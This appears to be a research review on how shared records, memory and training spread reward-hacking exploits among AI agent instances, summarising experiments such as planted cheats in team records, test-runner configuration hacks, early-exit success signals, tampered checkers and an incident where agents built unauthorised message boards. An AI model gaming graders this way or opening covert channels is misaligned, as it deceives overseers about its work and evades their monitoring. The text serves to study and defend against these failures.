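| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 3.63% | 1 or 2 at most |
| PRISM, a scheduler for AI models | under 1% | 0.38% | about 1 at most |

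On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling would need over 30,000 times as many samples. On transaction scheduling, where the lead is only 2% to 4%, it would need about 30 to 500 times as many. These estimates are rough, and probably too low where the gains from sampling are shrinking. Still, they show that separating instances might lower a task's score by only a few percent while removing several bits of selection.

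The transaction-scheduling task, which asks for a program that schedules 300 database transactions efficiently, is an example of what a search can find with those extra bits. One evolutionary search produced a program that scheduled only three of the transactions, and the automatic scorer accepted it with a score 5.06 times that of the best independent sample. The independent samples had apparently missed this exploit. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required all 300 transactions, the lead fell to a factor of 1.02. Building on earlier programs had therefore improved honest performance by about 2%, and the rest of the gain came from cheating.

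Once the exploit appeared, selection spread it through the archive. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. The winning program used it in only three of the 120 runs on this task, and none of the winning programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so finding it was partly luck. Other scorers had faults too. In 22 of the 120 runs on PRISM, the program with the best raw score handled too few requests, and an additional check excluded it.

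### Starting from one's own work or from someone else's

Unlike independent sampling, evolutionary search lets the model revise a program after seeing test results and lets each attempt start from what others found. An instance can revise its own programs from test results without communicating with others, so some of evolutionary search's advantage may not come from sharing.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on 40 programming contest problems. Each method could use up to 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, about four dollars' worth. The model received its results on five public test cases, and the researchers scored the final program on hidden ones.

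| Method | What each attempt could use | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The problem alone | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolution with an archive | Several earlier programs | 27 | 1,402 |
| Separate attempts with revision | Its own earlier programs | 54 | 1,560 |
| Connected attempts with revision | Notes, and usually the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Letting the model revise its own programs added about 130 points. Starting later attempts from the best program found so far had no measurable effect, and the 18-point difference between the last two rows is well within the noise. The archive made results worse, partly because earlier programs filled almost half of each prompt and left fewer tokens for new ones. Even with twice the tokens, the archive method scored 108 points below the connected attempts.

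This is the most encouraging result of its kind for a developer who wants to separate instances. Separate attempts did no worse than shared ones, as long as each could learn from its own mistakes. But 600,000 tokens is a small budget, and each separate attempt lasted only six turns. In the earlier example of an exploit that takes five findings, sharing matters most when no single instance has enough tries to finish alone, so a contest problem that one attempt can largely solve won't show that effect.

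Xu and colleagues also tested withholding error messages and results on individual test cases. The model then fully repaired a partly failing program on its next turn 36% of the time, instead of 52%, but the final scores weren't measurably different. A check that reveals less may therefore have little effect on final results in some tasks, which supports limiting what passes through that channel.

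Cumulative search did better in other experiments. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares methods of writing programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with each method producing 64 programs per run. The evolutionary methods kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs. Counting programs instead of tokens favours evolution, but repeated prompting had levelled off so early that extra tokens wouldn't have helped it much. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found that the best balance between many separate runs and fewer, longer ones depends on the task, the method and the total budget.

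### Memory from earlier tasks

The experiments so far concern many attempts at one problem. A shared memory store also carries lessons from one task to the next, which helps only if later tasks resemble earlier ones and the agent saves the right things.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with abstract puzzles in which an agent has to work out a rule for transforming a grid. The 200 puzzles used 25 rules. Each rule returned several times with a new grid, so an agent could reuse the rule but not an old answer. The study penalized agents for each demonstration they requested and each wrong answer, and measured how much memory reduced the total penalty.

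An agent based on GLM-5.3 Flash saved about 25% on rules it had met before when it managed its own memory. Storing old demonstrations and replaying them saved 44%. One reason for the gap was that the agent's software showed it only six memories at a time, chosen before the next puzzle was revealed, so the agent saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told the agent to write, test and store a program for each rule, the saving rose to 74%.

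None of these memories measurably helped with rules the agents had never encountered, but training did. Lenton and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, and the trained model saved 29% on new rules. The saving rose to 40% when two users with different puzzles shared the model being trained, but four users did no better than two. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the agent software, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash supplied knowledge that ordinary sharing between copies would not.

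Memories transfer better between coding tasks, which have more in common. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from five sets of tasks and tested the agents on a sixth. With GPT-5 mini, general lessons raised the average success rate from 52.3% to 56.0%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. Raw records of commands and their results helped less, and on one set of tasks they lowered success from 31.5% to 27.0%. The control agents had no memories and were given no extra computation to match what was used to produce them, so these figures don't measure the gain for equal computation.

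The knowledge that transferred was mostly practical, such as how to avoid errors in a particular computing environment and how to check one's work. Kim and colleagues found that task-specific code mattered much less. This is a problem for a developer who wants to share useful lessons while keeping exploits out. A note that a safety check skips a certain folder is also short, general and about the environment, so a store designed to pass on the most transferable lessons would tend to pass it on too.

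Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how Claude models decide what to save before they know what they will need. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) reports that the benefit of saved facts depended on how they were arranged. On questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, agents with an organised wiki met 87% of the marking criteria, compared with 73% for agents that could only search. Search worked well when one document held the answer.

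Newer models were also better at choosing what to record. Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files while playing the video game Pokémon Red and earned one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and earned four. Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general, so its notes can't account for the whole difference. Yang also reports that memory helped less when agents had to record only failures. A developer might still want that rule, because reports of success can carry exploits that nobody has noticed.

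### When memory does harm

An agent that accumulates memories can perform worse than one with no memory. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that kept adding lessons from successes and failures without merging or removing any. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after agents had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one without memory scored 0.31.

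Some harm comes from agents writing at the same time. In a contract-analysis task that Lorica describes, agents updating one shared table preserved only 41 of 57 required facts. Rebuilding the memory with a separate page for each contract recovered all 57.

A more troubling cause is success for the wrong reasons. Song and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning can still produce a correct result and then enter the memory as a trusted lesson. Their system, Hippo, makes several attempts at each task, and a language model judges both the result and the reasoning. Hippo draws lessons from attempts that fail or succeed for the wrong reasons, then merges them with older lessons or replaces the older ones they contradict. On a set of web tasks, Hippo raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.2% to 72.9%, while two existing memory systems made almost no difference.

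Hippo's judge checks for accidental successes that could spread an exploit, but it can catch only faults that it recognises in the record of the attempt. Its extra attempts also take effort, and Song and colleagues recommend that future studies compare memory systems with simple retries. As a further reason for caution about what memories contribute, they cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing condensed memories with meaningless symbols didn't consistently lower success.

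A shared store can be dangerous even when the agents using it get poor average results. Outdated facts and bad advice can lower an agent's success on ordinary tasks, while one accurate note about a flawed check still helps it exploit that check. Evaluators would have to count exploits directly to measure the danger.

### Where useful gains and exploits coincide

Sharing seems to help most on long tasks where partial progress is visible, such as the kissing number problem, and on tasks that recur in a similar form. Both features also help exploits accumulate. Partial scores can guide a search towards a flaw as well as a solution, and an exploit is worth recording only if later instances will face the same check. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported cheating in a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind had built to solve mathematical problems.

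But the tasks where sharing helps most are not always the ones most vulnerable to exploits. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, building on earlier programs helped GPT-5 mini most on the Heilbronn problem, where the scorer checked that every solution was valid and they found no exploits. The exploit that inflated scores most appeared in transaction scheduling, where gains without exploits were only 2% to 4%. How well the scorer checked solutions mattered more than how long the task was. Five tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that developers should be most willing to connect instances where the check is hard to exploit, and should first separate those where the check is weak and sharing adds little.

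A compromise may be easier for tasks that divide into independent parts, such as searching many files for vulnerabilities. Agents on such tasks benefit from knowing which parts others have covered, but they have less need to know how others worked. A developer could let them share a list of assignments and completed files while keeping their methods private. Anthropic's comparison didn't test this arrangement, but a follow-up could add it along with the missing control group of 45 agents without a forum.

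## Whether shared records and memory spread exploits

Once one instance has found an exploit, other instances that read about it in a shared record may learn a method they wouldn't have found themselves, or they may see that a cheat passed and infer that cheating is allowed. A record can also hold pieces of an unfinished exploit, which a later instance may put together. Only this last case is cumulative search in the strict sense. The other two don't contribute to discovering the exploit, but they affect how many instances use it afterwards.

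Most experiments don't separate these effects. They provide strong evidence that reading about an exploit in a shared record changes how instances behave, but much weaker evidence that instances combine one another's partial findings into new exploits.

### One faulty test and a record of teammates' work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests, and to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous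 round. Most entries had a label, either "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests or "rejected" if it didn't.

Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Once an accepted cheat appeared in a team's record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the effect of the record, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. The effect was still very large in a better comparison, an experiment in which Vaid wrote the records in advance. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

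These results don't hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. And because no honest solution could pass, the rates are for agents that had to choose between cheating and failing.

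To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Part of this gap may exist because some problems made all agents more likely to cheat.

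### Learning a method or inferring permission

Vaid changed the record in several ways to find out why agents copied the cheats. The table gives some results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from experiments with slightly different conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
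| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no such sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat marked accepted, with the sentence | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Permission can lead agents to cheat even when they aren't given a method. The sentence about acceptance contains no code, yet it raised cheating from 6% to 44%. It also explains why 33% of agents in live teams cheated in the first round, when their records were still empty.

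An example without official approval raised cheating at least as much, to 64%. Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had marked it as rejected. Vaid gives more weight to permission, because agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning and because changing the label changed the result. But the 64% is hard to explain unless many agents also lacked a working method and took one from the record. That figure doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of teammates' behavior, since code from a teammate also shows what teammates do. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, cheating rose only from 7% to 20%.

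The quality of the example also seems to affect whether agents copy it. In one comparison, agents copied cheats written by other agents 57% of the time, but those written by the experimenters only 13% of the time. A study that plants artificial exploits could therefore underestimate how readily real ones spread.

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code still cheated. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where agents could still learn the method from it. Developers who plan to inspect shared material may therefore need to do more than reject the cheats they find. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

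A record can encourage cheating even if it contains no cheats. When the record showed six honest teammates failing the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty. The agents could tell from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass. A developer who lets agents record only their failures, to keep exploits out of the store, would still be giving later agents this clue.

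The figures for accepted cheats are probably the closest match for a world model, because a plan that exploits an error in the model is recorded as accepted. But permission matters only to an instance that recognises the plan as cheating. If nobody has noticed the error, an instance reading the record sees a successful plan and no rule against it. It should be at least as ready to copy that plan as it would be to copy an accepted cheat, provided the plan works from its own starting point.

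### Whether cheating carries over to new problems

A shared memory store is dangerous mainly if what one instance learns affects later tasks. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be chance with 168 agents in each group. In the networks, up to 30% of agents cheated on their first problem, but all 3,055 followed the rule on their second.

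These results are encouraging for a developer who shares short notes instead of whole transcripts. But a cheat in these experiments had to fit one particular faulty test, so notes about the first problem could offer little help with the second. A note that a safety check skips a certain folder, by contrast, would help with every task that uses the same check.

### Whether agents heed warnings

In Vaid's experiments, warnings often slowed the spread of an exploit, which partly determines how much it is reused before a repair is ready. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In the networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

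Warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted by the automatic check. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated with that label, compared with 20% with no label. An error in a world model normally produces an approval, so this is a serious weakness for warnings about world models.

The source and wording of a note also matter. An honest agent's ABORT note, placed above its own code in the record, barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. A written admission that the test was faulty had a larger effect, cutting cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer who knows about a fault but can't fix it yet should therefore mark it wherever the check's result appears. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

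### Exploits that work on many tasks

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied exploits that work on almost any problem checked by the same grader. One adds a configuration file that makes the testing software report failed tests as passed. Another ends the test program early with a signal that means success.

Hu and colleagues first produced agents that cheated without being told to, by training small open models on synthetic documents about the exploits and then rewarding them for passing a grader the exploits could fool. Fourteen other models without this training then saw the cheating agents' work. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one. They manually checked 400 such submissions and confirmed that all were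 hacks.

They tested several ways hacks could spread. In one test, the reader saw a few passing programs that the cheating agent had written for other problems. In the shared-memory test, the cheating agent and the reader both attempted 12 problems in turn, and the reader could consult all earlier submissions and grades from both agents. In a third test, the cheating agent wrote a plan in ordinary language, the reader wrote the code, and both could revise their work after seeing the results. The table shows how often readers used a hack when the cheating agent mainly relied on the configuration file.

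| Model reading the work | Five programs from other problems | Shared memory | Written plans, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 29% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0% | Not tested |

The first two columns of figures count submissions, while the last counts problems on which the reader used a hack at least once. With a clean planner, the rate was at most 1% for every model.

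Shared memory spread the configuration-file hack to eight of the fourteen models. The highest rate through memory was 61%, for Qwen3-235B, with a different cheating agent whose code contained better excuses for ending the test early. Memory usually spread hacks less than a selection of passing programs did. One likely reason is that the memory store started empty and also held failed attempts and the reader's own work, so a smaller share of its contents were hacks.

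Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never picked up the configuration-file hack from code examples, but often used it when a plan described it. They could evidently write the hack, so they probably either didn't notice it in the examples or didn't see how it could help them. Plain-language lessons, which many memory systems try to extract, may therefore spread an exploit to models that wouldn't learn it from raw records.

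Even GPT-5.5, which almost never used a hack on its first attempt, used one in 15% to 25% of the cases where that attempt failed and it saw the error messages. The rate depended on the number of examples. An evaluation that stops at the first attempt would have missed this behaviour.

### Why the rates differ so much

Vaid's 94% and the 0% to 61% that Hu and colleagues measured through shared memory come from very different situations. Both records showed whether code had passed, so pass/fail labels alone can't explain the gap. But Vaid's agents also read a sentence about acceptance, saw a cheat for the problem they were working on, and had no honest way to pass. The agents reading Hu and colleagues' shared memory had to recognise a general exploit in code for other problems, and could often pass honestly.

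How easily an exploit spreads also depends on its form. With five examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file 74% of the time but the quit command only 15%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while a command to quit looks unrelated to the task.

The studies tested different models, and neither supports a simple ranking of developers. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every cheat in Vaid's experiments while OpenAI's models copied them. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

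Honest success also limits how far an exploit can spread. Hu and colleagues describe this with a formula for chains of agents, in which each generation learns from programs that passed in the previous one. Suppose a small share x of those programs are hacks and each reader sees k programs chosen at random. About kx of the readers see a hack. If each of them adopts it with probability θ, and readers otherwise pass honestly with probability u, then

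share of hacks in the next generation ≈ (kθ/u) × x.

Suppose readers see five programs (k = 5) and have a 10% chance of adopting a hack they see (θ = 0.1). If they solve 80% of problems honestly (u = 0.8), the multiplier kθ/u is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. If they solve only 25% honestly, the multiplier is 2, so the hack's share of programs doubles every generation until hacks are common. This assumes that nobody invents the hack independently.

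The experiments broadly support this. On the full set of problems, hacks generally became less common along a chain as honest solutions diluted them. On problems that the reader's model usually failed to solve, hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in some chains that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. When another agent combined several candidate programs into one, the hack almost never survived if an honest candidate had also passed.

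A memory store that selects the most successful entries would break the assumption of random choice. If a flawed grader scores hacks higher than honest work, readers will see the hacks more often than they would under random choice. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues let a coordinating agent assign problems, several coordinators favoured the cheating agent, which would expose more teammates to that agent's code.

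### Habits in one agent's memory

An instance can also learn exploits from its own past. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. Each run had ten games, and the model remembered the earlier ones. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always cheated again. Two other models never opened the file in this setting.

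The behaviour that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" has simpler explanations. Once the model knows where the answer is, cheating takes almost no effort. The runs with one cheat may also be those in which the model was most inclined to cheat from the start. There were only 20 runs per model, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if memory saves a model from having to search for an exploit again, and a shared store could save many instances from that search.

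Agents can also learn a harmful shortcut without any sign that they are cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent records of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In one medical case, the agent had learned that reassurance earned good ratings, so it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. With these records, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases, while no model made any without them.

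These cases resemble exploits that nobody has noticed, because the memories accurately record what scored well. But Shao and colleagues wrote the memories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the 60% doesn't show how often such memories would arise in practice. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built its own memory. Its behaviour on test requests was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. One simulated history can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a single rewarded mistake can make an agent much less safe. If many instances had shared that memory, the change could have affected all of them at once.

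Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced unsafe choices from 72% to 51% on average. In Vaid's experiments, a similar notice saying that the record was only for information reduced GPT-4.1's cheating from 86% to 80%. Such instructions are easy to add, but neither result suggests that developers can rely on them.

Memory can make an agent behave less safely even when no single entry describes an exploit. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from ordinary software tasks for three rounds. Afterward, it refused 54% of harmful coding requests, down from 99%. A reviewer checking its memory for dishonest or dangerous notes might have found nothing to remove.

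### Building an exploit from partial finds

None of these experiments tests the earlier example, in which five findings by different instances combine into one exploit. The clearest evidence that linked attempts can find what separate attempts miss comes from the history of a single instance.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models a task in which a high score required editing a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its score, wrote about how it could improve, and tried again with all its earlier attempts in view. GPT-4o mini found the cheat in 2% of 512 such runs, but never in 10,000 separate attempts. If each run contained ten attempts, the runs included only about half as many attempts in total. For more capable models, the rate rose from near zero in separate attempts to as high as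 97% in these runs.

The separate attempts received no scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from that of feedback. The exploit was also fairly simple, since the model mainly had to learn that honest reports scored badly and that it could change the checklist. In the most extreme task, which required a model to change the program that calculated its own reward, reflection alone never led to success.

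Each run involved one instance, but the result probably applies to connected instances too, because another copy of the model that read the same attempts and reflections would have the same information. The effect needn't be weaker when the attempts come from another agent. Vaid's agents all copied a cheat that appeared to be a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

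Some examples from longer searches come from systems that keep an archive of programs, including the transaction scheduler that Oved and colleagues caught omitting almost all its transactions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that improves coding agents by modifying earlier versions. One goal was to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. A checker detected these false reports using special markers in the logs. In one line of descent, a new version removed the markers and scored highly without solving the problem. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking functions.

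Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs parallel threads that build on one another's best results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the programs that checked its solutions. The researchers tried between 2 and 20 threads on one problem and found that more threads reached good solutions sooner but used more model calls in total. They don't report a comparison with threads that couldn't share results. These cases show that cumulative searches find exploits, but they don't show that separate searches with the same effort would have missed them.

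The chains studied by Hu and colleagues come closest to cumulative improvement between agents. One chain began with a cheating agent that usually submitted only a command to end the test early. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents then learned from one another's passing programs over six generations of difficult problems. Later agents placed the command inside otherwise normal code and justified it in comments more often and more persuasively. Qwen3-235B cheated 67% of the time when shown five programs from the sixth generation, compared with 12% when shown five from the original agent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 15% to 41%, while GPT-5.5's stayed below 2%.

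The underlying exploit was the same throughout, so the chain didn't discover a new flaw in the grader, but the exploit did spread more easily. Part of the increase may be due to the change of model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that started the chain and would probably write more convincing code anyway. Comparing Gemini's first-generation hacks with its sixth-generation ones, using the same readers, would show how much the agents had gained by building on one another's work.

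## Whether training passes discoveries to later instances

Deleting a shared record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it in training. If one instance's exploit passes the check and the developer trains a new model on the transcript, every copy of that model becomes more likely to use the exploit, even if it starts with an empty memory and is kept separate from other instances while it runs.

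### How training on accepted work multiplies an exploit

Suppose exploits always pass the check, honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and 0.1% of attempts are exploits. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 exploits and 19,980 honest attempts pass, so exploits make up about 0.5% of the accepted work. If the developer trains a model to match that work, about 0.5% of the new model's attempts will be exploits, and the next round will start from that higher rate.

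Let x be the share of attempts that are exploits and u the honest pass rate. Each round multiplies the odds of an exploit, x/(1 − x), by 1/u, which is five in this case. If a filter removes a fraction f of the exploits before training, the multiplier falls to (1 − f)/u.

| Rounds of training | No filter | Filter removes half the exploits | Filter removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
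| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 11% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 76% | 9% | 0.003% |

The filter has to remove more than 80% of the exploits before their share starts to fall. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time instead, removing just over 20% would be enough. Exploits therefore spread fastest through training on tasks that the model usually can't do honestly.

The example assumes that each new model exactly matches the accepted work, that the exploit keeps passing and that honest attempts never improve. In practice, training on honest successes should raise the honest pass rate. If the rate rose to 50%, the multiplier without a filter would fall from five to two. Developers also mix in other data, which slows the growth further. A filter can remove only the exploits it detects, so if nobody has noticed the model error, the column with no filter applies.

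### An experiment with 1.2% exploits

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this example. A model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with the test for its answer. It can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were exploits that o4-mini had come up with unprompted. The researchers trained smaller models on this collection, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on new puzzles with the same flawed test.

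Only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning without the first stage. Several others also learned to when it was included, among them Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, but Llama 3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

Keeping only the passing attempts barely raised the share of exploits, because nearly all of o4-mini's attempts passed anyway. Most of the increase came during reinforcement learning, which works like many small rounds of the example, each making the model more likely to do whatever has just scored well.

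The models seem to have learned both a particular exploit and a wider habit of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. There it instead wrote the expected answers into its code.

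Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were exploits, and about half the time when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, but took longer to get there when there were fewer exploits. A filter that misses some exploits may therefore only delay cheating.

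With every exploit removed before the first stage, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy tested. But this filter required an exact check of whether each puzzle had been solved. A developer with an equally reliable check for real-world plans would have little need for a flawed world model.

Even a perfect filter may not stop training from making a model more likely to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had a model write answers under instructions that encouraged cheating, removed every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without those instructions. The model still became more likely to cheat, possibly because the answers included its reasoning, and in about a third of them it stated an intention to pass the tests. A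 developer might do better to filter on reasoning as well as results, although the reasoning behind an accidental exploit would look innocent.

### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from its past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed and misused the systems around them, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which would have encouraged further attempts. One agent, asked to recreate a program, gained access to the original and submitted a copy.

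Agents in training also communicated in ways OpenAI hadn't authorised. The overall rate of this communication stayed fairly constant during the run OpenAI examined, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit while training with an official tool for working with other agents, where cooperation helped them, and carried it over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

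The research model trained while agents were already using an improvised message board. When OpenAI's rebuild of the shared service erased that board in July, agents based on the model found another way to post messages on the service within three days. Clearing a memory store removes what instances have written, but if training has taught them to look for such a channel, they can start a new one.

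It is less certain that training caused this. OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident, and it reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the board. Agents invented the first board before any model had trained with access to it. In the quiz experiment by Tan and colleagues, copies of several models also shared answers through a wiki without prior arrangement. The rise in misuse during training could partly reflect growing ability, since a more capable agent finds more ways around an obstacle.

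METR's independent investigation doesn't settle whether training passes discoveries to later instances, because it focused mostly on the week of the attack rather than the earlier training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. The most direct test would be to retrain the research model without the transcripts in which instances used the message board.

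### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering assumes that a harmful trait is visible in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to the trait, they trained another copy of the original model on this text. The second copy often acquired the trait.

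van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and tested new cases. In one of them, a Qwen model named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on data from a copy told to love him, compared with 0.06% after training on data from an ordinary copy. Inspecting the data would probably not have helped. When they examined the numbers from a copy told to love pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish them from ordinary ones. But the effect varied greatly. Qwen became less likely to name some animals, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect at all.

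The effect seems to depend mainly on how similar the two models are. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that transmission in the original experiments required both models to share a base or behave alike. They also cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues for student and teacher models that start from the same weights. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, it can't move further from the teacher by the measure used to train the teacher. A developer who trains each version of a model on the previous version's work could easily meet the similarity condition.

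Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When a Qwen model had its default system prompt in both training and testing, it mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers. With no system prompt in testing, the rate was at most 13%, close to the 9% it started with.

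Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls across ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same model trained on numbers generated by the previous generation. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next in 56% and the tenth in 21%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements inside the model still detected the preference. A test under different instructions could miss something that training has passed on. These figures come from three chains of models, two of which the researchers chose because the first model's output passed their filter unusually often.

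The trait in these chains faded because nothing selected for it. Vo and colleagues cite similar work by Roe and colleagues, in which most traits faded or held steady over repeated training. An exploit is different because it helps work pass the check, so selection favours it in every round. Subliminal learning also passes on a general tendency better than a precise method. Number sequences could conceivably transmit a tendency to cheat, but are much less likely to transmit the fact that a safety check skips a certain folder.

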